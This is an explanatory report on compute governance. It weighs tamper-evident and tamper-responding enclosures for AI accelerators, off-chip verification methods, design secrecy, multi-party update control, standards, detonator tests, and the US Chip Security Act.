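Researchers who propose governing AI chips cite HSMs as evidence that a sealed computer can resist tampering by people with physical access to it. They accept that nobody has yet sealed an accelerator in the same way. They disagree about how much to rely on an enclosure and how much on inspectors, guards and equipment outside the chip.

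### From licences to enclosures

Much of this work began with two reports from January 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues. Petrie and Aarne cite both for the idea that an accelerator should stop working unless its licence is regularly renewed.

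According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the RAND report describes a GPU with keys fused in at the factory. The GPU checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it, and it can attest to its own state. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access to the chip may still use fault injection to bypass that check. An enclosure should keep the attacker's equipment away from the chip.

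Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature on HSMs that the best enclosures are very difficult to get through. They think states can probably get through them, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They therefore treat HSMs as a technology to adapt, if engineers can solve the problems of size and heat.

O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that most research on physical protection concerns smartcards and other low-power chips, and that nobody has tested the existing methods extensively on the chips used for AI training. A component that has survived in a bank would also attract much stronger attackers if it guarded an AI chip. They want researchers to retest such components under these conditions. If chip makers will not cooperate, researchers could start with FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture.

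*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed cooling and fast connections between chips as unsolved problems for such enclosures. The connections have since improved, and VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every data link between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called the lack of protection across several GPUs the central limitation. Nvidia's new rack appears to remove that limitation, but encrypted links do not stop an owner from opening the rack. Cooling has become harder because newer accelerators produce much more heat.

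*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing hardware can protect the weights of smaller models, but that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. The TEE.fail attacks weaken the claim about weights when the suspected attacker operates the building where the hardware is kept.

### Seals first, or self-destruction?

Petrie and Aarne would start with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want a design that operators could deploy within one to three years. The work would be part of a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Engineers would borrow seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear materials monitoring, and the design would probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

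They rank tamper resistance lower, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. They would make a tamper-responding enclosure a separate project if someone found a promising design that could stop a state that acts openly. Governments with access to classified research might be better able to judge whether it would work.

The main objection to tamper evidence is that it may come too late. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days, so a run of that length would fit between two quarterly inspections. O'Gara and colleagues also think the thoroughness of inspections is clearly limited. They would prefer protection that stops the attack, so that the agreement does not depend on trusting everyone with access to the chips.

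Defenders of tamper evidence can reply that cameras keep working between inspections and that opening thousands of chips is hard to hide. Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do it to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Even if inspectors checked a random 1% of chips and recognised tampering in only one in ten of the opened chips they examined, a state that had opened 2,048 chips would have about a 13% chance of escaping detection. This is a good reply if the state wants to appear compliant, but not if it has decided to leave the agreement.

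Only a tamper response that disables the accelerator could stop such a state from using its chips. O'Gara and colleagues accept that deleting information is easier than destroying a working circuit. One of their suggestions is for the manufacturer to build part of the circuit from reconfigurable logic, so that the tamper response could disable it by deleting its configuration. However, an attacker who copied the configuration from one chip might be able to load it into others, as with the encrypted firmware that Petrie and Aarne considered.

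The choice also depends on who guards the building. A forum comment, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, describes GPUs kept in something like a military base. If a thief would need months to make useful computers out of stolen GPUs, as the comment assumes, the enclosure would only have to slow the thief down, and technicians could open it for repairs. The guards would still have to notice the theft. This arrangement suits a government protecting its own chips from foreigners, but it does not help foreigners who distrust that government unless they supply some of the guards.

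### Checking the data centre from outside the chip

Some recent proposals try to avoid trusting anything inside the accelerator. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts and added to existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would make sure the monitoring devices were correctly installed and wired, but would not have to examine the inside of any chip. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

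*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one such method in detail. A device on the data centre's outgoing connection calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data passing through. The inspectors store the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick a fingerprint at random, and the operator has to repeat the original work in a separate facility and produce the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints match often enough, the inspectors can conclude that the operator had no spare time or computing power for hidden work.

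Suppose each fingerprint covers 150 packets of data and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first fingerprint covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to record this split to reproduce the fingerprint. If each fingerprint covers more data, the fingerprints take less storage, but checking one means repeating more computation. Checking a fingerprint that covered a month of data would mean repeating a month's computation.

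The storage appears affordable. For 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, a year's output comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes

Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that nothing is compressed and every token is sent separately.

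This leaves far fewer devices to protect than sealing 100,000 accelerators would. But somebody still has to protect those devices and make sure no data leaves by another route. The method also checks only that the operator ran the declared work, not whether that work was allowed, and it cannot stop a chip from running.

An enclosure could therefore be one of several safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. With several layers in place, an attacker who got through an enclosure might still leave traces elsewhere.

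### Should the design be secret?

Makers of physical protection are less open about their methods than cryptographers, who usually publish everything but the key. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the sensors in the level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines. They think this is probably because attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware than in cryptography, so makers try to hide whatever would help them. For example, an attacker could use a drawing of the sensors to work out where to drill.

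Secrecy causes a different problem in a treaty, because a country will not want a sealed box from a rival in its data centres if it cannot check what the box does. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design and rules to be open source. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. FPGAs might be easier to check because their structure is more uniform. This could matter because O'Gara and colleagues warn that smaller features and extra metal layers make hidden changes harder to find in modern chips.

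O'Gara and colleagues also see a risk that publication would help people steal a company's designs or get around the protection. They would publish only how the chip's governance mechanism works.

The HSM cases give some support for publishing security designs. IBM published much of the 4758's design, and Anderson's group still could not get through its enclosure. The Luna CA3's undocumented firmware delayed its attackers by weeks, which would matter little to a state that had years. These are only two products, and neither case shows that publishing a mesh's exact layout would be harmless. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general design and give each unit a different, secret sensor layout.

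### One maker or several?

Critics of built-in controls often compare them with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave the authorities a way to read messages. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, the government repeatedly called the chip secure, an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is weak for a device that only reports a chip's location, but stronger for a guarantee processor, which can read an accelerator's data and stop the accelerator from working.

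Petrie and Aarne try to avoid giving one company or state that much power. The guarantee processor and the enclosure could come from different parties. The parties watching the factory could each publish a list of the chips' public keys, and anyone could compare the lists to look for fakes. The processor would accept a change to its rules only if enough parties had signed it.

If an update needed signatures from at least three of five signatories, for example, no state could impose a rule alone, but any three could block an update, including an urgent security fix. The designers could also guarantee owners a minimum level of service that no later update could remove, so that rivals could never switch a country's chips off completely. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could then repair a flaw in that minimum service without the owner's cooperation.

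Using several manufacturers would also make any one successful attack less useful. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that each attack works on only a fraction of the chips. But each design would need its own tests, and the weakest design may determine how many chips an attacker can unlock.

Adding more makers would not be enough to secure the route from the factory. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) left protection of the assembly chain out of scope, although inspectors need to know that a chip was genuine before it was sealed. Crypto AG's customers had the same problem, because a seal cannot remove a weakness that the maker has already built in.

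### A FIPS-style standard for AI chips

O'Gara and colleagues propose standards similar to FIPS 140 levels 3 and 4, with extra requirements for side channels and high-performance chips. They also suggest routine audits, which would give governments and operators evidence about chips in use as well as the samples a laboratory tested.

Such a standard would have to cover the connections between parts. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports that assembly lines rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres in 2023. One defence is component pairing, in which each part checks the identity of the others and does not work in an unfamiliar combination. A laboratory could test this by swapping parts between two approved accelerators.

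The proposals also call for protections that trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time. But a single faulty sensor might then set off the whole system, so an AI standard would need a limit on false alarms, which FIPS 140 does not have.

Frequent replacement of accelerators may help a standard keep up with attackers. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last around three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. If each generation fixed the last one's weaknesses, attackers would have to start again. Payment terminal approvals, by contrast, last about a decade. The advantage disappears if makers reuse the same enclosure. Older accelerators also stay useful for less demanding work after their replacements arrive.

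Petrie and Aarne would add red-team tests, in which skilled attackers try to break the complete system. These tests would give a better estimate of a state's chances of breaking it than a list of required sensors would, especially if the testers could destroy many samples.

### Is it enough to make cheating expensive?

Petrie and Aarne would accept an enclosure that makes cheating not worthwhile for most attackers. Intelligence agencies, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would add to the risk of getting caught. Their best argument is that governments already rely on arms agreements with imperfect verification.

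O'Gara and colleagues expect AI chips to need unusually reliable protection, because secretly avoiding the rules might bring major economic or military advantages. Regulators would want strong evidence that getting around that protection was expensive, but there is currently no published estimate of the cost for an accelerator.

The disagreement is partly about time. If opening the chips takes a year and other countries notice in the first month, they have time to respond, for example by cutting off supplies of new chips. But if a few thousand chips are enough to train a decisive model before anyone reacts, even a very expensive attack could be worthwhile. An enclosure's designers cannot settle the disagreement alone, because it also depends on how fast AI advances and what other countries are willing to do.

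### What has anyone built?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete tamper-responding enclosure around an AI accelerator, though researchers and companies have worked on separate parts of one.

The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, jonathan h writes that its product prevents changes to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. This is the company's own claim, and it does not appear to have released any test results. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use, which could help verify the accelerator's work but would not prevent anyone from tampering with it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested their radio-based detector in a desktop computer, not around an accelerator.

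In the most direct test of a tamper response, licensed specialists used commercial detonators costing about $9 each to try to destroy Nvidia P100 accelerators. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk by Mehmet, who works on hardware security for AI, reports that of six tests with detonators, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The detonator's position made a large difference. One placed inside the heatsink destroyed the chip, while another on top of the heatsink did not.

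Mehmet concludes that a well-placed detonator is effective and ready for immediate use. The tests support the idea that a cheap device can destroy an accelerator, but each successful arrangement appears only once in the results, and showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 successes. The tests included no tamper sensor, so they provide no evidence about detection or false alarms. A product would also need a container that protects the people who ship, repair and inspect it, which Mehmet leaves for future work.

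### What would US law require?

The main US bill on the subject, the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips and does not require a tamper-responding enclosure. It would require exported chips to verify their location and exporters to report credible information about tampering. For physical protection, it would give the commerce secretary a year to study "methods and strategies that prevent the tampering, disabling, or other manipulating" of the chips. The secretary would then have to require any measures found appropriate.

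A House version from June 2026 is weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require an exported chip to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and regular on-site audits could count. The secretary would have two years to study tamper prevention and could then choose whether to require it.

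The amendment also says that it does not direct the secretary to require features that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". A tamper response that permanently disables an accelerator looks very much like a kill switch. The amendment does not direct the secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States.

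The study could still be useful. It has to estimate the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale, which a FIPS certificate does not include.

Even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, but Nvidia did not confirm this. The staff were discussing location checks, so their answer is not evidence that Nvidia could build an enclosure.

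The bill has strong support in Congress. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it as one of three chip bills expected in the Senate's annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same ones. The Senate had not passed the package by 7 December, according to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026).

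Negotiators may have changed the wording since June. If the June text became law at the end of 2026 and the secretary used all the time allowed, the first requirement for physical tamper protection could come as late as the end of 2030, if at all.
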